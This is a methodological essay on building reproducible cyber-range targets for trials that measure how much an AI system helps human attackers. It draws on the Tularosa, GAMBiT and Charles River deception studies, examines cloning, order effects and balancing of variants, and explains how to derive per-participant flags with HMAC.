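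A specification is much easier to audit than a snapshot because reviewers can compare two versions line by line and find mistakes without starting a machine. In Pham's sample, for instance, the firewall rules refer to network segments called internal_servers and external_servers, but the layout defines only office and servers. The specification doesn't include the contents of a base image or a program's default settings, so reviewers also need the manifest.

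Restored and rebuilt targets also drift for different reasons. In a restored target, passwords and licences expire. A rebuild can renew them, and it removes any setting that someone changed by hand while testing. But it can also bring in updates from outside suppliers, which are harder to predict than expiry dates. For a trial that lasts a few weeks, restoring seems safer unless staff have pinned and mirrored every outside dependency.

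Another team can repeat the trial more easily from a specification than from snapshots, because a specification is small enough to publish and they can adapt it to their own servers. They still need the same images and packages. Yamin and Katt's sample file identifies the operating system by an ID from their own cloud, so another team would have to find a matching image, and they couldn't confirm the match without a digest of the original. Snapshots contain everything, but they are large, and software licences may prevent the original team from sharing them.

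The other team also needs software that can read the specification. Masaryk University offers a smaller tool, Cyber Sandbox Creator, that uses the same format as KYPO and runs on a laptop. Other researchers could use it to examine a small target without setting up a cloud, although a network of 110 hosts would be too large for most laptops.

### Building once and cloning for everyone

Staff can combine the two methods by building each machine image once from code, testing it and giving every participant a clone. CyRIS does this within a single run, and a trial can reuse the finished images in every session. *cyber range as code part1* (2026) describes a common pair of tools for this, Packer and Terraform. Packer installs an operating system and programs on a temporary machine and converts that machine into a template. Terraform then creates the range's machines from the template.

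IPng, which runs a networking lab, clones its machines from one base image, adds a few files to each and destroys the clones after use. Its staff update the base image now and then. Researchers using this method in a trial would have to leave the image unchanged until the last session or treat each update as the start of a new batch.

Cloning also changes how build faults affect a trial. Suppose one build in 20 contains a fault that the routine checks miss. If staff build separately for 130 participants, they should expect six or seven faulty targets scattered through the trial. If they build one target and clone it, there is a 95 per cent chance that no target has the fault and a 5 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number is the same, but staff can spend a week testing a single image, attack it repeatedly and discard it if anything fails, which they couldn't do for 130 separate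 builds.

After cloning, staff still have to connect the machines and add anything that should differ between participants, such as individual flags. They should keep these steps few and free of downloads, because each one runs separately for every participant. The finished images also go out of date. If a licence is about to expire, staff can rebuild the image from the same mirror and compare the old and new manifests. They should still treat the new image as a new batch, in case the comparison missed a difference.

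## The Tularosa and GAMBiT studies of professional attackers

Two American studies gave each professional attacker a separate copy of the same practice network, much as a trial would if it cloned a tested image. The studies measured how attackers respond to features meant to mislead them, so the researchers had to keep the rest of the network the same for everyone. They did not measure the effect of giving attackers an AI system.

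### Tularosa: a new copy for each participant

In *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, red teamers (professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own networks) spent two days attacking a fictional company's network. About half of them faced a network with decoys, which are fake machines that answer scans like real ones but on which every login and exploit fails. The other half faced a network without decoys. In both groups, the researchers told about half of the people that there might be deception on the network, which made four conditions. On the second day, everyone moved to a new variation of the network and all four groups' conditions changed, so the main comparisons use the first day.

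The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux, and 130 user accounts. Staff used some of the accounts while building the network so that the files and logs would look authentic. The decoy conditions added 50 decoys. Everyone in a condition received an identical copy of the network. *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) reports 139 networks launched over the whole study, equal to the number of participants.

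Each participant attacked from a laptop on a dedicated network with no internet connection. The laptop held a standard set of attack tools and a library of extra software. If someone asked in advance for another publicly available tool, staff provided it to everybody. A second laptop gave participants internet access to do research and report what they found.

*The Tularosa Study* gives no procedure for resetting a used network, and none was needed because each participant got a new one. But the paper also doesn't report any test of the individual copies, and Ferguson-Walter notes that the researchers collected no data from the hosts inside them. If a service had failed to start in one copy, the only evidence would have been in the recordings of that participant's traffic, keystrokes and screen.

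The participant might not have noticed either. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 60 of the professionals in the final analysis faced decoys, and only one of them correctly identified any. The designers made the decoys look real, so a broken server might be easier to notice. Some participants made the opposite mistake. One who had heard about possible deception, but whose network had no decoys, complained that the network was full of deception and that it had wasted most of the day. Organisers therefore can't rely on participants to tell them which targets are faulty.

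### Problems that Tularosa's researchers recorded

The study took 17 sessions, with up to ten people in a room. The researchers put everyone in a session in the same condition where possible, and did so for most sessions, so that uninformed participants wouldn't hear about deception from a neighbour. Each condition had about four sessions, so a problem in one session could noticeably change the condition's average.

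Ferguson-Walter and colleagues excluded all ten people in one session because it started late and left them less time. They also excluded the five people in the first session because of data-collection problems, and one person who did not meet the selection criteria, which left 123 participants. They could identify the late session because staff had recorded each participant's time on the task, but a slow server would have been harder to identify.

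The researchers found evidence of stolen files for 13 participants without decoys and 6 with them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). That difference of seven people is smaller than a full session, so a single session could have changed the result. An uplift trial could avoid this risk and still keep its arms separate by running both on the same day in different rooms.

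The sessions were also spread over 14 months, which Ferguson-Walter lists as a threat to the study's validity because participants keep learning about new exploits and techniques even if the network stays the same. The planted weakness that participants reported most often was the one exploited by EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. Participants in the last month had had a year longer to practise it than those in the first. An unchanged network can therefore become easier to attack over time, and the comparison will be biased if one condition has more late sessions than another.

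Isolation failed on the first day, when a participant changed the attack laptop's settings, joined a wireless hotspot and tried to download more tools. Staff then added a WiFi ban to the daily briefing. This participant is presumably not in the 2021 results, because the analysis left out the first session.

Every network had its own time server, which participants were not allowed to attack. The internet laptop, the heart-rate wristbands and the supervisor's phone kept time separately, which affected the measurements but not the targets. Staff filmed the computer screens with a time-stamping app to align the records.

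### GAMBiT: three experiments with simulated employees

Tularosa's network had no live users or defenders. Ferguson-Walter argues that real users could give one participant a way in that another never gets, and that human defenders would have added further variation. However, leaving them out made the network unnaturally tidy. She suspects that this made false warnings about deception less effective, because participants saw few ordinary oddities that they could mistake for deception.

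GAMBiT, short for Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats, instead used simulated employees who browsed the web, exchanged emails and transferred files throughout each session. The project was part of an IARPA programme on attackers' reasoning errors. In two of GAMBiT's three experiments, the researchers planted "triggers" in the network to provoke such errors. One trigger was a set of accounts whose names suggested administrator rights they did not necessarily have.

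The table gives the dates and changes that Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*.

| Experiment | Dates | Participants | Triggers | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 July to 14 September 2024 | 19 | Yes | |
| 2 | 9 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 | 20 | No | Hourly surveys now asked about reasoning and mood. Staff recorded traffic at more points. |
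| 3 | 1 February to 26 March 2025 | 20 | Yes, revised | The intrusion detector had more rules. Staff improved the keystroke records and added software that classified actions as rational or biased. |

Each participant had two eight-hour days and an isolated clone of a network of about 40 virtual machines. Everyone started from the same Linux machine, at 10.10.0.5, with the same tools. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2*, the information sheet for the second experiment, states that the addresses were identical in every participant's network. An address in one participant's notes or commands would therefore refer to the same machine in every clone, which makes the records easier to compare. The researchers put the same management subnets off limits to everyone and used firewall rules and monitoring software to detect and log violations.

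### How identical clones diverge during a session

Two clones that are identical at nine o'clock will differ by ten, partly because of the simulated employees. Suppose an employee's workstation occasionally sends a login across the network, and a participant who is listening can capture the password. If this happens at 10.05 in one clone and at 10.50 in another, the participant in the second clone waits 45 minutes longer for the same password.

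A traffic generator typically chooses each employee's next action, and the pause before it, at random. With the same seed, it makes the same choices in the same order in every clone, but not necessarily at the same moments. These timing differences matter if all the employees share one sequence of random numbers and each takes the next number on finishing a task. If an email takes two seconds longer to send in one clone, a different employee may take the next number, and behaviour in the two clones will diverge from then on.

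Staff can limit this by giving each simulated employee a separate seed or, better still, by generating the whole day's timetable in advance and replaying it in every clone. Using a single timetable may make the trial's result depend on that day's details, so the organisers might prepare several and use each equally often in both arms. Beltz and colleagues do not say whether they used a seed for GAMBiT's traffic.

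Scheduled jobs need a fixed time rather than a seed. If every session starts at the same clock time and staff turn off any random delay, a noon backup will start at noon in every clone. But participants will have reached different points by then. One who is already on the file server may see the backup program log in and learn the name of its account, while one who arrives at two o'clock would have to find the name in the logs.

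A seed can't control how quickly a service responds, because that depends on what else the physical server and its network are doing. A delay of a few milliseconds rarely matters to a person, but some exploits depend on timing or on how the target's memory is arranged. EternalBlue, for example, can succeed on one attempt and crash the same machine on another. In the screen recordings of Tularosa's control condition, which had no decoys and no warning, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found 235 EternalBlue success messages and 1,121 failure messages. Many of the failures were presumably against machines without the weakness, so these counts don't measure how often the exploit failed by chance.

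The participant's own actions change the network most. People in Tularosa's control condition had identical copies of the network, but they sent an average of 0.49 gigabytes of traffic with a standard deviation of about 0.6, as implied by the reported variance. Tarman and colleagues' script did the same thing whatever it found, but a person who sees a slow response may switch to another machine, so a small difference early in the day can lead to a very different attack.

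Organisers should leave this kind of divergence alone, because the trial is meant to measure how participants attack the network. But they need a rule for accidents. If a participant crashes the domain controller in the first hour, she can't complete any later step that requires it. Staff might restart crashed machines after a fixed delay or leave them off, as long as they do the same in both arms. If they restart machines only on request, AI-assisted participants may get repairs sooner because the AI system recognises the crash and tells them to ask. The measured uplift would then include the AI's help in getting repairs from trial staff, which would be useless in a real attack.

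### Comparing experiments from different periods

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups that had triggers with the group that did not. Participants with triggers did not get as far into the network (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real attack path (p = 0.003). They also set off more alerts in the intrusion detector, Suricata.

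Even with isolated clones, the results could have other explanations, because everyone without triggers took part in one period and everyone with triggers took part in two other periods. The p-value for progress is so close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 that even a small difference between the periods could have made the result significant.

Beltz and colleagues expanded Suricata's rules for the third GAMBiT experiment, so the same behaviour could raise more alerts than in the first two. Researchers can correct for this by running the traffic recordings from all three experiments through a single set of rules. They would also have to use only the recording points that all three experiments shared. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues generated Tularosa's alerts similarly, by replaying the recordings after the sessions.

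The surveys may have affected progress too. From the second experiment on, the hourly reports included 11 extra rating questions, six about reasoning and five about mood. If participants completed 12 reports and the extra questions took two minutes per report, they would have lost 24 minutes of their 16 hours. The questions might also have prompted them to reconsider a failing approach, when some triggers were designed to make them persist with one.

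The order of the experiments offers some protection. Suppose the triggers have no effect, but attackers improve steadily, so that the three groups reach five, six and seven machines on average. The first and third groups, which had the triggers, then average about six, the same as the control group. But the order doesn't protect against a change that happens once and stays in place. Beltz and colleagues made engineering improvements after the first experiment. If these helped participants reach one more machine, the averages would be five, six and six, and the triggers would appear to reduce attackers' progress by about half a machine.

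Comparing the control group with each trigger group separately would deal with both problems. A steady improvement would put the control group ahead of the first group but behind the third, and a single lasting improvement would put it level with the third. If the control group is clearly ahead of both, the remaining alternative explanations are mostly specific to the second period, such as the winter holidays or an unusually skilled group of participants.

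Beltz and colleagues say they varied the experiments deliberately, to separate the effects of the scenario from those of the participants' biases. They also used findings from the first two experiments to improve the triggers in the third. The first reason is less convincing, because when the triggers, the detection rules and the time of year all change together, comparing two experiments can't show which mattered.

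Neither reason required a separate period for the control group. Beltz and colleagues recruited and screened the people for the second and third experiments together. Every participant had an isolated clone, so the researchers could have randomly assigned people from this pool to clones with or without triggers in the same weeks. They might have had to finish revising the triggers first, which would have delayed the control sessions by a few months.

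The published records are also inconsistent about what the control group received. Beltz and colleagues say they removed all the triggers for the second experiment, but IARPA's information sheet for the same experiment mentions a network with seven triggers. The sheet may repeat a description of one of the other networks. A build manifest for each experiment would settle the question. The two papers also give different numbers of participants for the third experiment, 20 and 22.

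The AI provider may update its system during an uplift trial, which is another reason to run the arms at the same time. If researchers improve the target or the surveys partway through, they can start a new batch and compare the arms within each batch before combining the results.

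## The Charles River studies and the choice between one target and several

The GAMBiT researchers compared different people in different months. Charles River Analytics, an American research company in the same IARPA programme, instead had each participant attack twice, once on a network with a feature meant to mislead attackers and once on a network without it. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes five of these studies, all run on a commercial cyber range from SimSpace. Each study had 34 participants, who each completed two one-hour sessions, for about 340 hours of attacks across the five studies.

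Comparing each person with themselves requires fewer participants, because someone who is skilled in one session is usually skilled in the other. If scores in the two sessions correlate at 0.5, 34 people who attack twice give as precise an estimate as 136 people who attack once.

The researchers couldn't give anyone the same target twice. Suppose a participant spends most of his first hour finding a server's address, the flaw that lets him in and the folder that holds the company's designs. If he attacked the same network again a week later, he could copy the designs within minutes. Varying which condition came first would spread this advantage equally between the conditions, but half of the data would still mostly reflect what participants remembered.

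Each target therefore had two variants, with the same kind of task but different details. Because the misleading feature was part of the network, each variant needed a control build without it and a treatment build with it, which made four builds per study. An uplift trial with two variants needs only two builds, because the AI system is outside the target and both arms can attack the same build of each variant.

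| Study | Dates | Reasoning error the researchers tried to exploit | How the variants differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 September to 29 November 2024 | Overvaluing what one already has | Network structure and content |
| 2 | 21 October to 20 December 2024 | Ignoring how rare something is | Vulnerable services |
| 3 | 8 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | Favouring evidence that fits one's expectations | Type of data to steal |
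| 4 | 27 March to 28 May 2025 | Relying too much on a first impression | Network structure and content |
| 5 | 10 June to 8 July 2025 | Letting an inferior option sway a choice between two others | Network structure and content |

The table uses Guarino and colleagues' numbering, but two of the published data sheets are titled *CIRCE Study 3*. The one by Charles River Analytics (2025) covers the table's Study 2. The one by Guarino, Bhat and colleagues (2025) covers the table's Study 3, in which participants looked for financial files in one variant and human-resources files in the other.

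### Making four builds from one

*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, by Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, describes Study 2 in the most detail. Each participant started on a machine inside a company's network and could see two servers from it. Both servers had a flaw that let the participant read files outside the folders they were supposed to share. One ran fairly recent software, and the other ran old software that looked out of place on an up-to-date Windows machine. In variant 1, the recent program was the Apache web server and the old one was BusyBox. In variant 2, they were Bazaar and Spring, respectively.

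The target data was on the server with recent software. In the control version, the server with old software held only about 100 irrelevant files. The treatment version added about 20 distractor files that resembled the target data. The researchers expected the distractors to make people spend longer on that server if they ignored how unlikely its old software was.

Two developers did most of the work on each scenario in two to four weeks. The developers finished and debugged one build before they cloned it and edited the copies into the other three. Cloning it earlier would have meant fixing each bug four times and possibly missing a copy. However, debugging the first build tests only the parts the copies keep. Testing Apache and BusyBox doesn't show whether Bazaar and Spring work, so each variant needs its own reference solution.

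Guarino and colleagues used an automation tool, Puppet, for the initial set-up and wrote their own program for many later tasks, such as creating accounts and copying files to hosts. The program also removed traces of development by clearing the logs, the browser profiles and the folder that records which other machines a host has connected to. If that folder had not been cleared, a participant could have learned from the developers' connection history which server to attack next.

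The program also collected file hashes to identify changes. Guarino and colleagues do not report using them to compare the four builds, but other researchers could list every planned difference in advance and check the hashes against that list. In Study 2, for example, the control and treatment versions of variant 1 should differ by about 20 distractor files, apart from logs and other files that change on every start. Any other difference would be a mistake. The list of differences between variants 1 and 2 would be longer, and a reviewer would have to judge whether each planned change affects difficulty.

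Documents are hard to judge in this way. The team generated theirs with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which sometimes left blanks or used generic labels such as "data 1". Automatic format checks and better instructions reduced the problem. If one variant still had more of these fillers, participants could dismiss irrelevant files faster and find the target data sooner. A language model may also produce different text each time, so staff should generate the documents once, read them and store them with the build.

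With four builds, staff can also give a participant the wrong one. In *SaikoCTF*, Denker, Tinnel and colleagues (2025) report a check for this error in the hacking game whose A and B versions used the digits 4 and 9 as bait. After each session, scripts examined the recorded data to confirm that the misleading feature was present for the treatment group and absent for the control group. They also flagged missing recordings and time-stamp problems. An uplift trial could use a similar script to confirm that each participant received the assigned variant and to check whether the AI system was available.

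### An hour's error in the logs

During the Charles River studies, a daylight-saving change left some data collectors an hour off because the machines they relied on did not update their clocks properly. Guarino and colleagues do not say which study this affected. According to *CIRCE Study 1* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), US clocks went back on 3 November 2024, when Studies 1 and 2 were both under way. The next change, in March 2025, fell between Studies 3 and 4, so the error seems most likely to have affected Study 1, Study 2 or both.

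Each session lasted an hour, so an error of this size could place all of a participant's activity outside the session. If only some of the logs were wrong, a command in one log could appear to come an hour before the login, recorded in another, that made it possible. The researchers also needed to know when each attack started, changed stage and ended. They had not recorded all of these times properly in the early studies, so they had to reconstruct them from the participants' activity. They later added clear markers to the data.

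The error probably affected only the records. Windows compares clocks in universal time when it checks a login, so a wrong time zone doesn't stop two machines from communicating. But such an error could bias an uplift trial that measures the time to each flag if one arm had more sessions after the clock change.

Recording everything in universal time avoids the problem, and Denker and colleagues list their data that way. The Charles River data sheets use local time, which is not always clearly labelled. *CIRCE Study 4* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the time zone as US Eastern Standard Time, although every session took place after the east coast had switched to daylight time. An analyst who took the label literally could introduce another one-hour error.

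### Order effects and equal difficulty

Guarino and colleagues report no order effects in Studies 1, 3 and 4. In Study 2, the order in which people attacked the variants made a small but statistically significant difference to one of five performance measures. They conclude that their methods largely avoided order effects.

Bhat and colleagues identify the measure as the number of distractor files participants copied. This number increased more between the control and treatment sessions for people who attacked variant 2 first (p = 0.016). Chance could explain this difference. If the researchers tested about five measures in each of four studies, they ran about 20 tests, and on average one of them would be significant at the 0.05 level even if order had no effect.

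Study 5 was still running when Guarino and colleagues wrote their paper, and they promised to include any order effects in their conference talk, scheduled for 3 December 2025. The study's main results have since appeared in a data sheet. *CIRCE Study 5* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports 34 participants and a limited effect of the misleading feature, but does not mention order effects. Charles River Analytics lists a paper on Study 2 among its cybersecurity publications but none on Study 5.

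Even if there were no order effects at all, that would not prove the variants were equally difficult. Bhat and colleagues divided their 33 participants into four groups, so that each variant came first for some people and second for others, both with and without the misleading feature. They then calculated how much each person's results changed between the control and treatment sessions, and compared this change between people who had started with variant 1 and people who had started with variant 2.

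An invented example shows why this comparison can miss a large difference in difficulty. Suppose participants steal six files in a first session on the control version of variant 1. They steal two fewer on variant 2, one fewer with the misleading feature, and one more in their second session because of practice.

| Group | First session | Second session | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
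| A | Variant 1, control: 6 files | Variant 2, treatment: 4 files | −2 |
| B | Variant 1, treatment: 5 files | Variant 2, control: 5 files | 0 |
| C | Variant 2, control: 4 files | Variant 1, treatment: 6 files | +2 |
| D | Variant 2, treatment: 3 files | Variant 1, control: 7 files | −4 |

Groups A and B started with variant 1, and groups C and D started with variant 2. The average change is −1 in both pairs, so the test shows no order effect, although participants steal a third fewer files on variant 2. Within each pair, the harder variant lowers the treatment score in one group and the control score in the other, so its effect cancels out. Averaging all the scores on each variant reveals the difference, with six files for variant 1 and four for variant 2. Bhat and colleagues do not report this comparison.

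The cancellation helps when the aim is to measure the misleading feature. In the example, the average change across all four groups is −1, which equals the feature's effect. Researchers running an uplift trial can therefore get a fair result from unequal variants by balancing them, but they shouldn't cite the absence of an order effect as evidence that the variants were equal.

The order test was also not very sensitive. With groups of 16 and 17 people, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the scores.

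A later survey suggests that the Study 2 variants did differ. Bhat and colleagues asked 23 participants how many of 1,000 up-to-date Windows servers would have each program. The median answers were 150 for Apache and 20 for BusyBox, which fits the plan for variant 1, where BusyBox was supposed to look out of place. For variant 2, the medians were 10 for Bazaar and 50 for Spring, so participants thought the supposedly normal program was rarer than the suspicious one. Bhat and colleagues point out that most participants recognised all four programs as rare, but the variants still do not seem well matched on the property the study was about.

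Denker and colleagues had many more participants in their game. In one analysis of 170 people, the time people spent on the vulnerable path differed significantly between challenges (p < 0.05), while the effect of the misleading feature fell just short of significance (p < 0.08). If "challenge" means the A and B versions, as it appears to, the supposedly matched versions differed more clearly than the two conditions did. In two other challenges, Denker and colleagues suspect that the position of items on the screen influenced choices more than the planned manipulation did. Rearranging a list of servers to make a new variant may therefore change which server people attack first.

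Hints may have hidden other differences in the Charles River studies. Participants received timed pop-up messages, written as if from teammates, which directed them to useful machines or gave them the information they needed to continue. Someone stuck on a harder first step would eventually get past it, so the variants might look similar in the later stages. All but a few participants reached the parts of the network the researchers wanted to study. In an uplift trial, the same hints would give the unassisted arm some of the help the AI system provides, reducing the measured uplift.

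To claim that two variants are equally difficult, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would accept and show that the true difference is probably smaller. If 34 people attack both variants and their scores on the two have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.35 standard deviations in each direction. Even if the two averages were identical, a difference of a third of a standard deviation would still be plausible. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 standard deviations in each direction would take almost 400 people, several times as many as most uplift trials recruit.

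### Why attacking twice is riskier in an uplift trial

Study 2 had another order effect, which Guarino and colleagues do not mention. The number of irrelevant files that participants copied depended on whether they attacked the control or the treatment version first (p = 0.018). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the treatment's effect may have lingered. Someone who found tempting files in the first session might keep copying whatever he saw in the second. Practice could also produce this pattern. In the invented example, the average change is 0 for people who attacked the control version first and −2 for the others, even though the treatment has no lingering effect.

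An AI system is much more likely to have a lasting effect than a few misleading files. A participant who uses it in his first session may learn a command, a tool or a way of searching a network, then apply it in his unassisted session on the other variant. That would raise his unassisted score and shrink the measured uplift. Changing the passwords and the server software doesn't prevent this, because he remembers the technique rather than the details.

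Having everyone attack without the AI system first would prevent it, but the measured uplift would then include the benefit of practice. Researchers could instead vary the order and base the main result on first sessions only, but they would lose most of the precision gained by having people attack twice. For most uplift trials, one session per person is the safer choice. Participants then don't need a second variant, and the organisers can decide whether to use several targets on other grounds.

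### The argument for one target

With a single target, no participant is deliberately given an easier network. Staff can spend all their testing time on one build, compare every copy with one manifest and run one reference solution. An outside reviewer can examine everything participants attacked. With four variants, staff have to test four attack paths and compare four sets of files, and the reviewer has to decide whether dozens of deliberate differences matter.

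A single target also gives a more precise result than carelessly assigned variants. Suppose unassisted people capture four flags on an easy variant and two on a hard one, and the AI system adds one flag on each. If 60 per cent of the AI-assisted arm but only 40 per cent of the unassisted arm happen to get the easy variant, the arms average 4.2 and 2.8 flags, and the apparent uplift is 1.4 flags instead of 1.

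A fixed target is especially useful for comparing successive AI systems. If researchers repeat a trial a year later with a newer system and a new target, they can't tell whether a change in uplift came from the system or the target. Using the same target again rules out the target as the cause, although the participants may still differ.

### The argument for several

A precise result from one target may be true only of that target. Suppose the first step of an attack is to exploit a well-documented Apache flaw, and the AI system can supply a working command for it. Access to the AI might raise the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent. On an otherwise identical network with a more obscure flaw, it might raise the rate only from 20 to 30 per cent. A large trial on the Apache network would show an uplift of 40 percentage points with a narrow confidence interval, but that interval would account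 only for variation between participants, not between networks.

Psychologists have the same problem with the photographs, words and stories they show participants. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, point out that researchers usually choose a few such items from many possible ones, then analyse the data as if no others existed. If the chosen photographs are unusual, researchers can find an effect that disappears with new ones. Judd and colleagues recommend a statistical model that treats both the people and the items as samples, so that the reported uncertainty reflects both.

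For an uplift trial, the items are targets. If both arms attack the same targets, differences in overall difficulty largely cancel out, but differences in how much the AI system helps remain. No statistical model can estimate those differences from a single target, and two targets are barely enough. Suppose a very large trial measures uplift on each of two targets almost exactly, and finds 30 percentage points on one and 20 on the other. The average is 25, but if the researchers treat the two as a random sample of possible targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends more than 60 points in each direction. With eight targets and the same amount of variation between them, it would extend about six points.

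The calculation assumes that researchers draw their targets at random from the networks they care about, which nobody does. Variants cloned from one build are even less representative, because they share a layout, security settings and usually the same sequence of steps. That similarity makes them suitable for testing the same person twice, but researchers can learn little from them about other networks.

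### The same dispute in animal research

Researchers who study mice have argued about standardisation since at least the 1990s. Laboratories traditionally keep mice of the same strain and age in identical cages to make small treatment effects easier to detect. But when Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek compared three laboratories in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), some behavioural tests gave different results in different laboratories, even though all three had used the same strains and worked hard to equalise conditions.

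Würbel (2000), in *Behaviour and the Standardization Fallacy*, argued that stricter standardization could make such conflicts worse. The more uniform the conditions in one laboratory, the greater the risk that a result depends on them. Another laboratory can never copy every condition, so it may get a different result that is just as precise but specific to its own conditions.

Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009) developed the argument in *Environmental Standardization: Cure or Cause of Poor Reproducibility in Animal Experiments?* They reanalysed data from a study in which several laboratories had compared inbred strains of mice, and concluded that standardization was a cause of poor reproducibility. They described the analysis as a proof of principle. As a remedy, they favoured deliberately varying some conditions within each experiment, so that a result has to hold across all of them.

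*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger study with a weaker result. Six laboratories each put 64 female mice from two strains through five behavioural tests. Each laboratory used two designs, one that kept conditions as uniform as possible and one that varied the animals' age and the objects in their cages. Results from the varied design tended to agree better between laboratories, but the improvement was too small to overcome the large differences between them.

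This suggests that varying a couple of convenient factors is not enough if other factors cause most of the disagreement, but it does not refute Würbel's argument, because a result can still depend on local conditions. For a cyber target, the convenient factors would be the company's name, the network addresses and the contents of the files. These are easy to change and audit, but changing them probably has little effect on how much an AI system helps. Changing the main flaw, the operating system or the route between machines is more likely to matter, but also more likely to make the variants unequally difficult. The changes from which researchers would learn most about other networks are therefore the hardest to match in difficulty.

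### Balancing variants across the arms

Researchers can reduce this conflict by using several variants and assigning each one equally often to both arms. With 120 participants and two variants, 30 AI-assisted and 30 unassisted people would attack each variant. The organisers can schedule sessions in groups of four, one for each combination of arm and variant, and randomise the order within each group. This keeps the variants balanced over time, which matters if a server or an AI system changes halfway through the trial.

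The researchers then calculate the uplift on each variant and average the results. In the earlier example, the AI-assisted arm captures five flags on the easy variant and three on the hard one, compared with four and two for the unassisted arm. The uplift is one flag on each variant, so the difference in difficulty doesn't bias the result. It doesn't add much noise either, as long as the researchers compare people who attacked the same variant. If they pool the scores instead, the difference in difficulty makes each arm's scores look more variable and the uplift look less certain than it is.

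Balancing therefore preserves most of the precision of a single target. It can also help researchers notice when an AI system helps on only one variant, though not reliably. With half the participants on each variant, the estimated difference between the two uplifts is twice as uncertain as the estimated average uplift, so detecting a difference as large as the average uplift would take about four times as many participants as detecting the average itself. A trial that finds no significant difference in uplift between its variants has not shown that the AI system helps equally on both.

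Staff must still build and check every variant, and balancing can't correct for a broken one. If the last step is impossible on one of two variants, the measured uplift for that step is halved. The number of variants should therefore depend on how many the staff can test properly. For a trial meant to inform decisions about companies in general, two or three well-tested variants with different main flaws are probably more useful than ten that differ only in names and addresses. If the trial is mainly meant to compare a new AI system with its predecessor, one target is enough.

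## Individual flags and passwords

A trial that uses one target network for everyone can still give each participant different flags and passwords. If 130 people look for the same flag, one of them can post it online and the others can score without attacking anything. With individual flags, the scorer rejects a copied flag, and staff can see whose it was.

### Karlstad University's range

Karlstad University in Sweden introduced individual flags after its students had shared flags with each other. *The Cyber Range Lite*, by Martucci, Magnusson and colleagues, describes an earlier range where students attacked shared networks of virtual machines in Google's cloud. Students also left files behind, and the networks sometimes crashed. Staff restored the networks and created new flags, which took a lot of work. Each network cost €150 a month, so giving every student in a class of 42 a separate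 one would have cost €6,300 a month.

The new range, which 42 students used between January and March 2025, runs on containers instead. Every student has a separate network with unique flags and can reset it without help in an average of 30 seconds. Martucci and colleagues report over 100 hosts per network, but the network they describe has only 21 services, including 15 red herrings, so the larger figure may be the range's capacity.

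The server used about 100 gigabytes of memory on average for the 42 students and eight guests, which is two gigabytes each if all their networks were running. Five Windows virtual machines would need several times as much, and the range did not yet support Windows.

Martucci and colleagues do not report how the range generates its flags or how many students tried to submit another student's. Their results show that individual flags are practical for a class of this size, but not how much copying the flags prevented.

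### How often people copy flags

*Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues) measured copying in picoCTF 2014, a 12-day online hacking competition for American school students. For ten of the 66 problems, the organisers generated 100 instances with different flags and assigned them to teams at random. Teams submitted 127,412 flags for these problems, of which 1,081 (0.84 per cent) were wrong for the team's own instance but right for another. Excluding repeated attempts, there were 530 cases of copying.

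In 68 per cent of these cases, the team later solved the problem itself. If every team had been given the same flag, the remaining 170 or so would have counted as solutions, adding only about 1 per cent to the 16,604 genuine ones. But copying had a much larger effect on one hard problem, Repeated XOR, after someone posted its solution on a question-and-answer website. Only 182 teams solved it, while 42 submitted a copied flag and never solved it, which would have inflated the number of solutions by almost a quarter. Copying could have a similar effect on the last few flags in an uplift trial, which few people capture without help.

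Adults who attend a single session have less opportunity to copy than school students who compete for 12 days, so copying may be less common in a trial. Long flags may also discourage copying. Burket and colleagues found 165 cases for a problem whose flags were Disney song titles, but only three for one with random flags of about 40 characters. The second problem was also easier, so students had less reason to copy.

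### Deriving a flag from a secret key

Staff could store a random flag for every participant and step, but it is simpler to calculate each flag when they need it. They can use HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a message and a secret key into a string that nobody can predict without the key.

Suppose a trial has 130 participants and five flags, and staff need participant 37's second flag. They generate a random 256-bit key once and keep it on the scoring server. The message combines the participant and step numbers as P037-S02. The separator and leading zeros keep each message distinct. If staff just joined the numbers on a target with more steps, step 12 for participant 1 and step 2 for participant 11 would both become 112 and produce the same flag.

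The server then calculates:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are two fixed patterns. The server combines the key with ipad, appends the message and hashes the result. It then combines the key with opad, appends the first hash and hashes again. If the server hashed the key and message only once, someone who saw the full result could calculate a valid hash for certain longer messages without knowing the key.

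The output has 64 hexadecimal characters. Staff keep the first 16, say 9f3ac27be1045d68, and plant FLAG{9f3ac27be1045d68}. A random guess has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of matching any of the trial's 650 flags. The calculation gives the same flag after every reset, so any flag a participant has already written down still works.

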